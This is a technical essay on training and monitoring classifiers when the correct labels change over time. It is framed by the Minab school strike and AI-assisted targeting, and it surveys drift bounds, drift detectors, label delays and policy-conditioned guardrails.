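The AI in question is mainly Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite imagery, radar and other intelligence. Military staff use it to plan strikes in minutes instead of hours or days. It can also suggest targets and help rank them, and it uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents.

Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts. They said thousands of analysts built the target lists, and some missed changes in the imagery or failed to record public information about the school. The military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was fixed and already known. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human reviewers.

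Others give Maven a larger role. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times is more cautious, reporting that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

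Much of the criticism concerns speed. O'Connor reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that operators have very little time to check that each target is legitimate. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, said that false assumptions nobody challenged often caused such harm, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error. Even at a constant error rate, more targets mean more errors. If one target entry in a thousand were wrong in the way Minab's was, a campaign of 100 targets would probably include no such error, while a campaign of 13,000 would include about 13.

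The two sides are partly answering different questions, but the evidence favours the former officials on how the wrong label arose. The building changed use about a decade before the war, and the entry reportedly remained unchanged through several reviews conducted without wartime pressure. None of these accounts describes a model mistaking the school for a base in a photograph.

It is less clear whether AI made the error harder to catch in 2026. Cohen's sources connected the bypassed warnings to a rush for targets, and a tool that produces targets faster gives reviewers more to check. But the senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, so planners may have had time to re-examine a fixed site. Without the inquiry's report, it is hard to tell whether they were unable to check the entry or chose not to.

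Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have avoided the mistake depends on what information the AI is given. A model with recent images and internet access might well have found the school, but one given only the database entry could not have.

### A correct reading of a stale record

Suppose a classifier had received the database entry for the Minab building and applied the law of war to it correctly. In the notation used earlier, the correct label is f(x, s, r), where s is the building's current state. The classifier would have computed f(x, s′, r), where s′ is the state recorded in the database, a naval facility in use. If destroying such a facility offered a definite military advantage, the classifier would have wrongly labeled the school a "military objective", and a better understanding of the law would not have corrected the error.

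The imaginary school at the start looked the same from the air whoever occupied it, but photographs of the Minab building showed new walls, entrances and a playground. A system that compared the photographs with the building's entry could have flagged the conflict for a person to investigate.

Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem. If engineers took their answer key from the same database, they would score "military objective" as right for the school. If they also used those answers to train an image classifier, they would be training it to label a building with a playground as a naval base.

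## Training a classifier when the correct labels keep changing

Labels that were correct when recorded can go out of date, so engineers have to decide how much to rely on old examples when they train a classifier. They can train only on recent examples, give older examples less weight, keep several models and shift weight between them, or give the model the date as an input. These methods use dates because nobody has recorded which old labels still apply. If engineers know exactly what changed, as when a bank amends its definition of a suspicious transaction, they can instead relabel the affected examples or give the model the new rule along with each case.

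### How long a window to keep

The simplest method is to keep the latest n labelled examples, discard the rest and retrain at regular intervals. If n is too small, the model fits the accidents of a few examples, which causes statistical error. If n is too large, many labels come from a time when the right answers were different, which causes drift error. In an idealised model of drift, the two add up to roughly:

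error ≈ √(d/n) + nD

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how complex the available rules are. It is the largest number of points that those rules can label in every possible way. For rules that draw a flat boundary using nine measurements, it is 10. D is the drift per example, the most that any rule's error rate can change from one example to the next. The error on the left is how much worse the trained model does than the best available rule on current data.

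The average example in the window is about n/2 steps old, so a rule's error rate over the window can differ from its current error rate by about nD/2. The drift term is twice this, nD, because the difference can make the rule that training selects look better than it is and the best rule look worse than it is by the same amount.

To find the best n, set the derivative of the error to zero:

−½ √d · n^(−3/2) + D = 0, so n = (d/(4D²))^(1/3)

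At the best window size, the statistical error is twice the drift error, and the total is 3(dD/4)^(1/3). For d = 10 and D = 0.0001, the best window is about 630 examples and the bound is about 0.19, or 19 percentage points above the error of the best rule.

| Window n | Statistical error √(d/n) | Drift error nD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.010 | 0.326 |
| 300 | 0.183 | 0.030 | 0.213 |
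| 630 | 0.126 | 0.063 | 0.189 |
| 1,300 | 0.088 | 0.130 | 0.218 |
| 5,000 | 0.045 | 0.500 | 0.545 |

Halving or doubling the window adds only two or three points to the bound, but keeping 5,000 examples nearly triples it. Faster drift shortens the best window and still raises the bound. If D rises eightfold, the best window shrinks to a quarter of its length and the bound doubles. While drift continues, collecting more old data cannot bring the bound down to zero.

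The derivation follows *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012), with the constants set to one. The paper's result holds with high probability when the examples are independent and drift never exceeds D per step. The real constants depend on the available rules and on how much confidence the engineer wants, so 630 is an illustration, not a recommended setting. The formula is even less informative for a large neural network. With d at one million and the same drift, the bound is 8.8, although no error rate can exceed 1. The formula is more useful for deciding whether to lengthen or shorten a window than for predicting the error. A new law that changes many labels overnight breaks the limit on drift per step. Once enough new examples have arrived, the best window reaches back roughly to the day the law took effect.

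*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) traces this theory to Helmbold and Long in 1991. Long later showed that a learner can achieve an error proportional to (dD)^(1/3), and Barve and Long proved that no method can do better in general. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) extends such bounds to drift whose speed varies arbitrarily. The cube root appears again in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026), which analyses a fast algorithm for learning flat boundaries from noisy labels.

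Engineers rarely know the drift D, but Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) show how to choose a window without it in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*. Their algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest example. At each step, it compares the latest r examples with the latest 2r, using the rule whose error rate differs most between the two sets. If chance could explain the difference, it doubles the window; otherwise it stops at r. They prove that the resulting error guarantee is within a constant factor of what the best window would give. However, finding the rule with the largest difference can be hard for complex models, and the algorithm cannot shorten the window until new labels make the drift detectable.

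### Weighting old examples and combining models

A window counts each example fully until it drops out. Engineers can instead multiply every example's weight by a factor λ, slightly below one, each time a new example arrives. The trade-off is the same. If λ = (n − 1)/(n + 1), the weighted data have the same average age and the same effective sample size as a window of n examples. Matching the window of 630 requires a λ of about 0.9968, which halves an example's weight after about 218 new ones.

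After a sudden change, the decay scheme adapts sooner than the window but takes longer to finish adapting. When 100 new examples have arrived, old labels still make up 84% of the window but only 73% of the total weight under the decay scheme. After 630 new examples, the window contains no old labels, while under the decay scheme they still carry 14% of the weight.

An example's age is only a proxy for its relevance. If several examples arrive from each period, engineers can estimate how much each period differs from the present and weight its examples accordingly. An old period that resembles the present can then count for more than a recent one that does not. Mazzetto and Upfal describe work along these lines, but point out that it does not apply when only one example arrives at each moment.

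Another option is to keep models trained at different times and combine their predictions. Suppose a shop has a weekday model and a weekend model, and halves a model's weight whenever that model makes a mistake. If the weekend model's weight has fallen to 1/64 of the weekday model's by Friday night, the weekday model must make six more mistakes than the weekend model before the two count equally. The shop doesn't have to retrain the weekend model, but it gets some wrong answers before that model regains its influence. Mohri and Muñoz Medina instead set the weights by minimising a bound on the combined model's error on current data, though they report only preliminary experiments.

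### Giving the model the date

Windows, weights and ensembles respond to changes that have already appeared in the labels. If changes follow a schedule, a model that receives the date can anticipate them. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) formalise this idea in *Prospective Learning*. In standard learning theory, a learner takes past examples and outputs one rule, whereas a prospective learner outputs a sequence of rules, h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, one for every time step, including future ones. It aims to minimise the expected average error over the whole future.

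In one example, the input never changes, but the probability that its label is 1 alternates between 0.2 at odd times and 0.8 at even times. A learner that must always give the same answer will be wrong half the time on average. If it always answers 0, for instance, it is wrong 20% of the time at odd times and 80% at even times. More data does not help, because no single answer does better. A learner that answers 0 at odd times and 1 at even times is wrong only 20% of the time, which is the best possible result.

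Very fast retraining would make things worse here because the pattern reverses at every step. A learner that always repeats the latest label is right only when two successive labels agree, which happens 32% of the time.

De Silva and colleagues avoid storing an infinite sequence of rules by giving a neural network the time t along with the ordinary input. They encode t as waves, sin(πt/i) and cos(πt/i) for i = 1, 2, 3, .... The wave cos(πt) equals −1 at odd times and +1 at even times, so the network can use it to switch answers. In one experiment, the rule linking a number to its label reversed every 20 steps. The time-aware network's error approached zero, while three methods that output one rule for all future times did not achieve a low error. In a version with small colour photographs, attaching the time to the raw image instead of to a late layer of the network raised the error by almost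 0.2.

This approach needs dated labels and a pattern that continues. The candidate rules must also include a sequence close to the best one, and the proof that the method converges requires past losses to reliably predict long-run future loss for every candidate. Whoever builds the classifier also has to guess what kind of pattern to expect. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) compared the wave encoding with one that uses powers of time (t, t², t³ and so on). Waves worked best on a cycle, where the network with powers performed poorly, and powers worked best on a steady trend. On the cycle, a network that could reuse stored examples reached the best possible error after about 250 examples, while one that could use each example only once needed nearly ten times as many.

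Troops don't arrive at schools on a schedule that a learner could infer from dates. De Silva and colleagues also analyse a label that switches at random, flipping with probability 0.9 at each step. A learner that has the current label can predict the next one with 10% error. The lowest possible error rises to about 45% ten steps ahead and approaches 50% further ahead. A school's status would usually last much longer, but as a report aged, a forecast based on it would similarly move towards the overall share of schools in military use.

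A model given the date as an input could learn that pupils fill a school on weekday mornings in term time, which matters for proportionality, but it could not learn from the date that a battalion will move in on 3 March.

### Whether some models age better than others

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti tested how well different kinds of model perform as their training data ages. They used three dated datasets: 37,921 American high-school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, labelled by sex; 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, labelled by star rating; and abstracts of scientific papers from 2000 to 2025, labelled by subject category. For each of many cutoff dates, they trained every model on all the data up to that date, then compared its performance on held-out examples from the last training period with its performance on later periods.

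On the portraits, convolutional networks, which build up features from small patches of an image, were the most accurate at the cutoff. The two larger ones scored near 92.8% but later lost nearly 14 percentage points, almost the largest drop of any model tested. A small multilayer perceptron, a simpler network with no built-in treatment of image layout, lost only 7.1 points. Pretrained image encoders, frozen so that only a small final layer learned from the portraits, lost between 8 and 10 points. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust later, because it relies on details specific to that period, such as hairstyles.

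For someone choosing a model, however, its accuracy on later years matters more than how far that accuracy fell. The largest convolutional network averaged 79.0% on later years, the best of all 21 models. The small perceptron averaged 62.3%, and the frozen encoders averaged between 58% and 71%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the weaker models also had less accuracy to lose. The convolutional network kept about 68% of its advantage over guessing, and the perceptron kept about 63%.

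The results on the reviews were similar. Error grew the most for recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, but they still had lower error on later reviews than any frozen encoder or any model that ignored word order. On the scientific abstracts, most models lost about three points, and the choice of architecture made little difference.

Model size had no consistent effect on performance on later data. Accuracy on later portraits rose from 74.7% for the smallest convolutional network to 79.0% for the largest, but among vision transformers, which relate patches across the whole image, the largest did worst. On later reviews, the smallest transformer had the lowest error. The frozen encoders generally did worse on both portraits and reviews than the networks trained from scratch, despite being far bigger. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that their design does not fully separate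 the effects of size and architecture. All the models had fewer than 200 million parameters, which is small by current standards, so the study cannot show whether much larger models would lose less accuracy over time.

More recent training data made a larger difference on the reviews. Recurrent networks trained on reviews up to early 2014 had an average squared error of 1.10 on later reviews, compared with 0.72 for those trained on reviews up to early 2020. At the 2020 cutoff, the best and worst of the four families trained from scratch differed by only 0.09. Some of the improvement may come from the extra examples that a later cutoff adds, and the later models were also tested on a different and shorter set of periods. The study did not test any policy for deciding when to retrain.

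In all three datasets, the input contains much of the information that determines the label. No architecture could compensate for an input without that information, such as the aerial photograph of the school.

### Discarding only the examples that conflict

A window discards every old example, including those that still apply. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) tested a more selective method. A decision tree splits its training examples into groups by one feature at a time, making the labels within each group as uniform as possible. At each split, the paper's version also checks whether arrival time would separate the labels better than any feature, by a set margin. If so, it divides the examples being split into periods and drops the older periods whose mix of labels differs from that of the latest. It keeps older periods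 with a similar mix, which helps when earlier conditions return.

The finished tree does not use the date to label new cases, because they would all arrive after the last division in time and the date could not distinguish between them. Unlike prospective learning, which uses time to predict, the method uses it to select training data.

Gower-Winter and Krempl ranked 17 methods on 24 data streams. They retrained the ordinary and filtered trees every 50 examples and scored each method with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the correct labels beyond what chance would produce.

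| Training data for the tree | Mean rank out of 17 (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Latest 50 examples | 10.85 |
| Latest 100 | 8.50 |
| Latest 250 | 6.93 |
| Latest 500 | 5.21 |
| All examples | 7.02 |
| All examples, filtered | 5.21 |
| Latest 500, filtered | 4.79 |

As the window formula predicts, the ordinary trees did best with windows between the shortest and the full history. Filtering the full history did as well as keeping the latest 500 examples, and combining the two did slightly better. These are averages, and results differed widely between streams. The 500-example window scored 0.56 against 0.28 for the full history on an insect-classification stream with recurring drift, but 0.57 against 0.71 on a stream called Rialto.

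On one artificial stream, the choice of training data affected the score much more than the choice of model. The stream's inputs keep the same distribution while the boundary between the labels keeps moving, so old examples increasingly contradict new ones. A decision tree, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and two neural networks each scored 0.38 or 0.39 when trained on all the data, and between 0.73 and 0.76 when trained on the filtered data. Ensembles designed for streams can do about as well without the filter. Of the three that Gower-Winter and Krempl tested, two scored 0.72 and 0.76, although the third scored 0.52.

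The evidence for filtering is weaker on the real streams. Gower-Winter and Krempl say that training on all the data is often viable, and suggest that in many streams the old and new labels do not conflict for similar inputs. They also acknowledge that the filter can miss a change that swaps two equally common labels, because it compares only the mix of labels. *CaDrift* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator of artificial test streams that includes such swaps. In its experiments, classifiers' accuracy tended to drop after a change in the relation between inputs and labels, then recover gradually.

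How quickly labels arrive can matter as much as the method. When Gower-Winter and Krempl updated one streaming tree every 50 examples instead of after each one, its kappa fell from 0.61 to 0.45 on electricity-price data and from 0.63 to 0.19 on a stream of outdoor objects. On both streams, predicting the latest label again did at least as well as every trained model.

Repeating the latest label works only if that label is correct. If engineers had retrained a classifier every night on the database behind the Minab strike, each night's training set would have had a new date but the same outdated label for the school. Windows and weights should therefore use the date someone last checked a label, even if a system has copied it since.

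## Detecting that the correct answer has changed

Retraining every night uses labels and computing time even when nothing has changed, while retraining once a year can leave a model wrong for months. Engineers would therefore like an alarm that goes off when the correct labels change. The easiest alarm to run would monitor only the inputs, which arrive immediately and need no labeling. It could show that a car detector has started to receive pictures of snow, but not that soldiers have moved into a school that looks the same as before.

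### Why inputs alone are not enough

The proof takes a few lines. Let X be the batch of inputs that a monitor receives, and let T(X) be anything it computes from them, such as an average, the model's predictions or the model's confidence. The monitor raises an alarm when T(X) falls in some set A. Under pure concept drift, P(y|x) changes but X keeps its distribution. Whether T(X) falls in A depends on X and nothing else, so

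P_before(T(X) ∈ A) = P_after(T(X) ∈ A)

The alarm therefore goes off exactly as often after the change as before it, and a bigger batch or a better choice of T doesn't help. The proof requires the whole batch to have the same distribution before and after the change, including how the inputs vary together and the order in which they arrive.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) gives a version that also covers small changes in the inputs. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new input distributions give to any event. A monitor used to distinguish the two conditions can achieve a balanced accuracy (its average accuracy over the two) of at most (1 + δ)/2. This limit is 50%, no better than chance, when δ = 0, and 55% when δ = 0.1.

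A fixed model computes its confidence from x, so a change in the labels alone will not make it less confident, though many engineers hope that a model's confidence will fall when its answers go wrong. Sanderink tested this with a second model that estimated how wrong the first would be on each case, and used the average over many cases as a warning score. The tests measured AUROC, the probability that a bad batch gets a higher warning score than a good one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.955 on small photographs that had been corrupted, but exactly 0.500 when only the labels changed. For a model that ranked shares, it was about 0.55 at picking out the days when the ranking failed.

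Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran a similar test on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. Four monitors tracked the borrowers' data and the model's scores, confidence and uncertainty. Changing only the loan outcomes did not change any of the monitors' readings. The proof guarantees this result, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

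Some people cause this kind of drift on purpose. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who change their methods while keeping their transactions statistically similar to legitimate ones. Troops do much the same when they stay indoors and hide their vehicles from aerial observers.

A monitor needs information beyond x to overcome the limit, such as the correct labels of some recent cases, an observation of the state s, or notice that somebody has amended the rule r. In the earlier example, troops went from using 10 of the 1,000 identical-looking buildings to using 200. Inspectors who visited 100 of the buildings at random would have expected to find about one occupied before the change and about 20 after it.

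In Sanderink's share-ranking study, an index based mainly on how past rankings had turned out scored 0.721 at identifying bad days. Sanderink proves that guaranteed detection of pure concept drift from a model's inputs and results requires outcome information, but does not prove that this information is sufficient. The trading policy that used the index had a lower Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) than a policy that never stopped trading, at 1.88 compared with 2.73.

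### Monitors that compress too much

A monitor can also miss a change that is present in its data, as can happen with conformal test martingales, a family of monitors with strong statistical guarantees. Such a monitor scores how typical each new example is and ranks that score among the earlier ones. If the order of the examples carries no information, every rank is equally likely. The monitor bets imaginary money that the ranks are not evenly spread, and a growing balance is evidence of change.

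In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) constructed a change that such a monitor cannot detect. Each example was a pair of numbers, x and y, with averages of 0 and a correlation of one half. The score was the probability density of y given x, which is the ideal score for prediction. When both averages moved to 2, the monitor's fortune grew past 10²⁵⁵. When the average of x moved to 20 and that of y to 10, the new points were far from the old ones, but the fortune did not grow. The second change did not affect the relation between x and y, so the scores kept the same distribution.

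Failing to detect this change does not harm prediction, because a forecaster who used the old relation would still be right. The change is covariate shift, the opposite of the school's case.

In a follow-up, *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) trained a classifier on handwritten digits and used its highest class probability as the score. The experiment then replaced each digit in the test stream with a handwritten letter that had nearly the same score. The monitor could not distinguish these letters from the digits, although it quickly detected letters chosen without matching their scores. This failure is more worrying because the classifier can only answer with a digit, so its answers would be useless.

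The monitor fails because it reduces a 784-pixel picture to one number, so it cannot detect any change that preserves the distribution of that number. A score that compares how likely an example is after a particular change with how likely it was before can detect that change, but engineers would have to know in advance what the change will look like. Using several different scores lets the monitor detect more changes, though it can still miss some.

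### Watching the error rate

When correct labels do arrive, the simplest thing to watch is how often the model is wrong. The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, does this with two numbers. After i cases, p is the share the model got wrong, and s is the standard error of that share:

s = √(p(1 − p)/i)

DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when p + s was lowest. According to *From XAI to MLOps* (2024), it gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift at p_min + 3s_min. When it gives the warning, it starts building a new model while the old one continues to make the predictions, according to *Learning under Concept Drift*.

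Suppose the lowest point comes at 1,000 cases with an error rate of 0.10. Then s_min = √(0.10 × 0.90/1,000) ≈ 0.0095, so the warning level is about 0.119 and the alarm level about 0.128. If the model's error rate then doubles to 0.20, p rises slowly because it still includes the first 1,000 cases. If errors arrive at exactly that rate, the warning comes after about 105 more cases and the alarm after about 240.

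A longer stable record makes DDM slower to detect a change. After 10,000 cases at the same error rate, the alarm level falls to 0.109, but the old cases also weigh more in the average, so the same doubling of the error rate takes about 640 cases to trigger the alarm. ADWIN, another common detector, reduces this problem by comparing the older and newer parts of a window and dropping the older part when they differ significantly.

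*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that a change in class balance alone can trigger either detector. Suppose a model misses 30% of frauds and wrongly flags 5% of honest payments. If frauds rise from 10% to 40% of cases, its error rate doubles from 7.5% to 15%, even though it handles each class as well as before. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) uses labels to split the evidence into a part about how common each label is and a part about the examples within each label, so a monitor can tell the two kinds of change apart.

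*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) notes that detectors of this kind respond only to significant rises in error. If a change makes some wrong answers right and an equal number of right answers wrong, the error rate stays the same and the detector misses the change.

Detectors are hard to evaluate on real data because nobody knows when the real changes happened. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that an alarm shows only that the groups of cases chosen for comparison differ, and that better accuracy after retraining does not prove that drift occurred. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift, then inserted changes at known points. Of the 14 detectors they tested, SEED, STEPD and ABCD consistently did best. But shuffling also removes seasonal patterns and trends, so a detector may raise more false alarms in practice than in such a test.

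### One school among ten thousand

Suppose a model classifies 10,000 buildings with an error rate p of 0.10, and soldiers move into one school that it had labelled correctly. This new error raises p by 0.0001, while the standard error s is 0.003, 30 times as large. DDM raises an alarm only if p + s climbs two standard errors above its minimum, which takes about 60 additional wrong answers. An alarm sensitive enough to detect a single new error would go off constantly by chance. *The Window Dilemma* likewise observes that a concept with very few samples may be fundamentally undetectable.

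The change can be revealed by evidence about that school, such as a neighbour's report, a photograph that contradicts the building's entry, or a visit. At Minab, this evidence included the new walls, the playground and the analyst's reported note in 2019. An error rate would not have identified the building, and it might even have been very low.

Testing each building separately can produce many false alarms. If a test on each of 10,000 buildings gives a false alarm 1% of the time, every round produces about 100 of them, perhaps alongside one real change. A flagged building therefore needs a closer look before anyone changes its label. If the school's status has changed, somebody should update its record, because retraining the model, as one would for drift, would not help.

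### When labels arrive late

An error-rate detector can only use cases whose correct labels are known. Solozobov reports that labels for card fraud take 30 to 180 days to arrive, because customers have to notice and dispute a payment. Labels for consumer loans take 12 to 36 months, and investigations of suspected money laundering can last for years.

The delay in getting labels can matter far more than the choice of detector. If a bank handles 100 payments a day and each label takes 90 days to arrive, the 240 cases that DDM needed in the example above would come in within three days, but the alarm would not sound until about day 92. A detector that needed half as many cases would sound the alarm little more than a day sooner.

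Partial outcomes can reveal a change sooner. Sanderink's model predicted share returns over 20 trading days. Scoring the predictions on the first part of that period gave alarms a median of 25 trading days earlier than a slow-moving average of completed results. However, early outcomes can mislead if they differ systematically from final ones, and some labels have no useful early form, such as whether a loan will default, because a one-month-old loan has had little time to do so.

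Companies often monitor inputs and predictions until the labels arrive. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) at American Express present a fast way to monitor inputs. They compare batches of new and old inputs and test whether the distance between them has grown. They acknowledge that the method can detect a change in the distribution of inputs, P(x), whether or not the relationship between inputs and labels, P(y|x), also changes, but it can't detect a change in P(y|x) alone.

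The labels that arrive first may also be unrepresentative. If people review only the cases on which a model was unsure, the reviewed cases will have a higher error rate than the rest. Adding a small random sample of the confident decisions gives a fairer estimate of the overall error rate, although it means paying for labels on cases the model mostly got right.

### When a label turns out to have been wrong

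A label can change without any change in the world. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of just over one million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with none from 2015. The labels come from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. An app counts as benign if no engine flags it and as malware if at least four do. The dataset excludes apps with one to three flags as uncertain.

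Suppose no engine flags a new app, but a year later five do, because antivirus companies have learned to recognise it. Its label goes from benign to malware, although the file hasn't changed. If the companies instead raise a false alarm and later withdraw it, the label goes from malware to benign. About 45,000 of the 369,906 malware samples in the dataset had exactly four flags, so losing one flag would have moved any of them into the uncertain group.

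A batch of such corrections can look like drift. In the DDM example, the model had made 100 errors in 1,000 cases. Suppose analysts then reverse 19 verdicts that the model had agreed with. The recomputed error rate is 0.119 and p + s is about 0.129, which is high enough to trigger an alarm even though no app has changed.

If engineers mistake this for a change in the world, they may discard the old data and train on recent examples. They would throw away thousands of correct labels and keep any uncorrected mistakes among the recent ones. They should instead correct the wrong labels and recheck the other labels from the same source.

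Comparing files helps to tell the cases apart. If the same file has received two different verdicts, the most likely explanation is a correction or a new definition of malware (a rule change). An exception is an app that downloads code from a server and turns malicious when the server's owner changes that code. To recognise this status change, analysts need to know when the app began to misbehave, not just when the engines flagged it.

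Real change in the dataset is also large. Haque and colleagues trained a gradient-boosting model on apps from 2013 and 2014. It missed 1.7% of the malware in held-out months from those years, an average of 51% in 2016 and 2017, and 64% from 2018 to 2025. It wrongly flagged less than 3% of benign apps throughout. Each rate covers only malware or only benign apps, so a change in the proportion of malware cannot by itself explain the rise in missed malware. Changes in apps and new malware families probably explain much of it, though label errors may contribute.

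### What to do after an alarm

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured the consequences of late or mistaken alarms. They audited typed decision models, which receive a situation, a question and a list of possible answers as text, and return a probability for each answer. One model, Laya, chose among five intents for each request to a voice assistant. It handled the request alone when its confidence passed a threshold, and otherwise escalated it to a person. The aim was at least 95% accuracy on the requests it handled alone.

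Each stream contained 9,000 requests. At some point between the 3,000th and 5,000th requests, two pairs of intents swapped labels, which is concept drift in its narrow sense. Audits covered a random 5% of the model's own decisions. A wrong automatic action carried a penalty of 10, and each escalation or audit carried a penalty of 1. Retraining carried no penalty in the main analysis.

| Method | Cost per request | Windows below 95% accuracy after the swap | Retrainings per stream with a swap | Retrainings per stream with no change |
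|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adapt | 0.883 | 96% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrain on an ADWIN alarm | 0.883 | 96% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrain on a DDM alarm | 0.838 | 65% | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Brom and Weigang's own retraining loop | 0.825 | 93% | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Retrain every 3,000 requests | 0.806 | 62% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Re-estimate accuracy at each confidence level | 0.781 | 38% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reset the threshold every 500 requests | 0.773 | 21% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

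ADWIN almost never detected the swap. DDM triggered retraining about as often when nothing had changed as when the labels had swapped, so its alarms were little evidence of a swap. This is partly because the audits supplied only about 25 labels per window of 500 requests. If accuracy fell from 95% to 85.5%, in line with the average loss of 9.5 points, 25 labels would reveal about one error before the swap and three or four after it. Brom and Weigang's own loop retrained only on strong evidence, and its median first retraining came 2,792 requests after the swap.

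The two best methods in the table left the model unchanged and used recent labels to decide which requests it could still handle alone. They escalated more of the others to people. Resetting the threshold needed 572 human labels per 1,000 requests, compared with 133 for the retraining loop. Escalating every request would cost 1 per request, so even the lowest-cost method saved only 23%. In a later run, re-estimation that discounted old labels faster lowered the cost to 0.762. Brom and Weigang had not specified these comparisons in advance, and the threshold method had ranked last in their tuning runs, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

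Retraining also carries a risk that this experiment did not test. A broken sensor and a real change in the correct labels can both raise the error rate, and a model retrained on the broken sensor's data learns wrong answers. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for this problem. The system retrains only if a detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the labels in the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there are signs of trouble but any of these conditions is not met, it alerts a person. A new model first handles 20% of cases and then all of them, and the system returns to the old model if the new one does clearly worse or if the inputs look corrupted.

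The precautions take time. When labels arrive 800 cases late and the training window is 2,700 cases, the procedure cannot retrain until about 2,690 cases after the change. Testing the new model takes another 3,700 cases, for a total of about 6,390. If the correct labels change again before then, the procedure never catches up.

Sadeghian and colleagues expected their retraining procedure to beat simpler policies across 13 data streams, but it did not. When the penalty for retraining equalled the penalty for a single error, either retraining at fixed intervals or retraining on every alarm had the best average result on every stream. At higher penalties, the procedure beat both of these policies and doing nothing on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties. Before any real change occurred, it retrained between one eighth and one third as often as the policy that followed every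 alarm. But on the stream with subtly corrupted data, which they had designed the rollback to handle, it lost to policies that simply retrained. Removing the trial period for new models improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams when the retraining penalty was low.

The two studies gave people different jobs, which is why they seem to disagree about the value of involving people. In Brom and Weigang's experiment, a person answered each escalated request, which prevented an error that would have cost ten times as much. In Sadeghian and colleagues' simulation, each alert cost money but the old model kept answering every case, so alerts alone could not prevent errors. An organisation whose staff receive alerts but cannot stop or override the model should expect the same result.

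## Giving the model the rule that is in force

Retraining a classifier after a rule change requires new labels, but somebody has usually already written down the new rule. Engineers can give a model that text along with each case, and replace the text when the rule changes again. This kind of model is called a policy-conditioned classifier. In the earlier notation, the rule r becomes an input, so the model no longer has to infer it from old labels.

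The method works only if the model follows the text it is given, even when that text conflicts with its training. A person or system must also choose the right version of the text, which for past events is often an old one.

### One image under several policies

Online platforms use image guardrails, which are models that decide whether to pass or block a picture. A medical education site may permit nudity in a medical context, while a family site blocks all nudity, so a guardrail should pass an anatomical photograph on the first site and block it on the second. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of such cases called PolicyShiftBench. Each of its 2,000 prompts combines one of 265 images with seven policies, one for each category of risk, such as violence or private information. The model should block the image if it breaks any of the seven policies. For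 262 of the images, the right answer is "pass" in some prompts and "block" in others.

To produce the labels, Song and colleagues had three AI models describe each image by attributes, such as exposed body parts, real weapons or a medical setting, and took a majority vote on each attribute. A program then applied the policies to the attributes. Because the description is separate from the verdict, the program can relabel every stored image after a rule change without anyone looking at the pictures again, provided the new rule depends only on attributes already recorded.

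Ordinary scores can hide a model that ignores the policy. Suppose a model blocks every picture that shows a weapon. If half of the policies permit weapons, it is right half the time without having read any of them. Song and colleagues therefore pair prompts that share an image and a risk category but have opposite correct answers, and give credit only if the model gets both right. A model that always blocks weapons scores zero on these flips. One specialised guardrail, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, had a flip score of only 3.2 out of 100, although its F1 was 59.2. (F1 combines the share of blocked images that really broke the policy with the share of violations that the model caught.)

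### Randomised policies and boundary pairs

Song and colleagues trained their own guardrail, PolicyShiftGuard, in two stages, starting from Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that reads text and images. The first stage used 3,000 examples in which the policies' order, identifying codes and positions varied at random. The model therefore had to read each policy's text, because it could not learn a shortcut such as "the third policy is always about drugs".

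The second stage used boundary pairs, in which two prompts have the same image but one policy blocks it and the other permits it. Training rewards the correct answer to each prompt, as usual, but also compares the two. Let s₊ be the model's score for "block" under the blocking policy, and s₋ its score for "block" under the permitting policy. The extra loss is

L = max(0, m − (s₊ − s₋))

where m is the gap that the engineers want. If m is 1 and the two scores are 2.0 and 1.8, the loss is 0.8, and training pushes the scores apart until the gap reaches 1. Because the picture is the same on both sides, the model can open a gap only by using the policy text.

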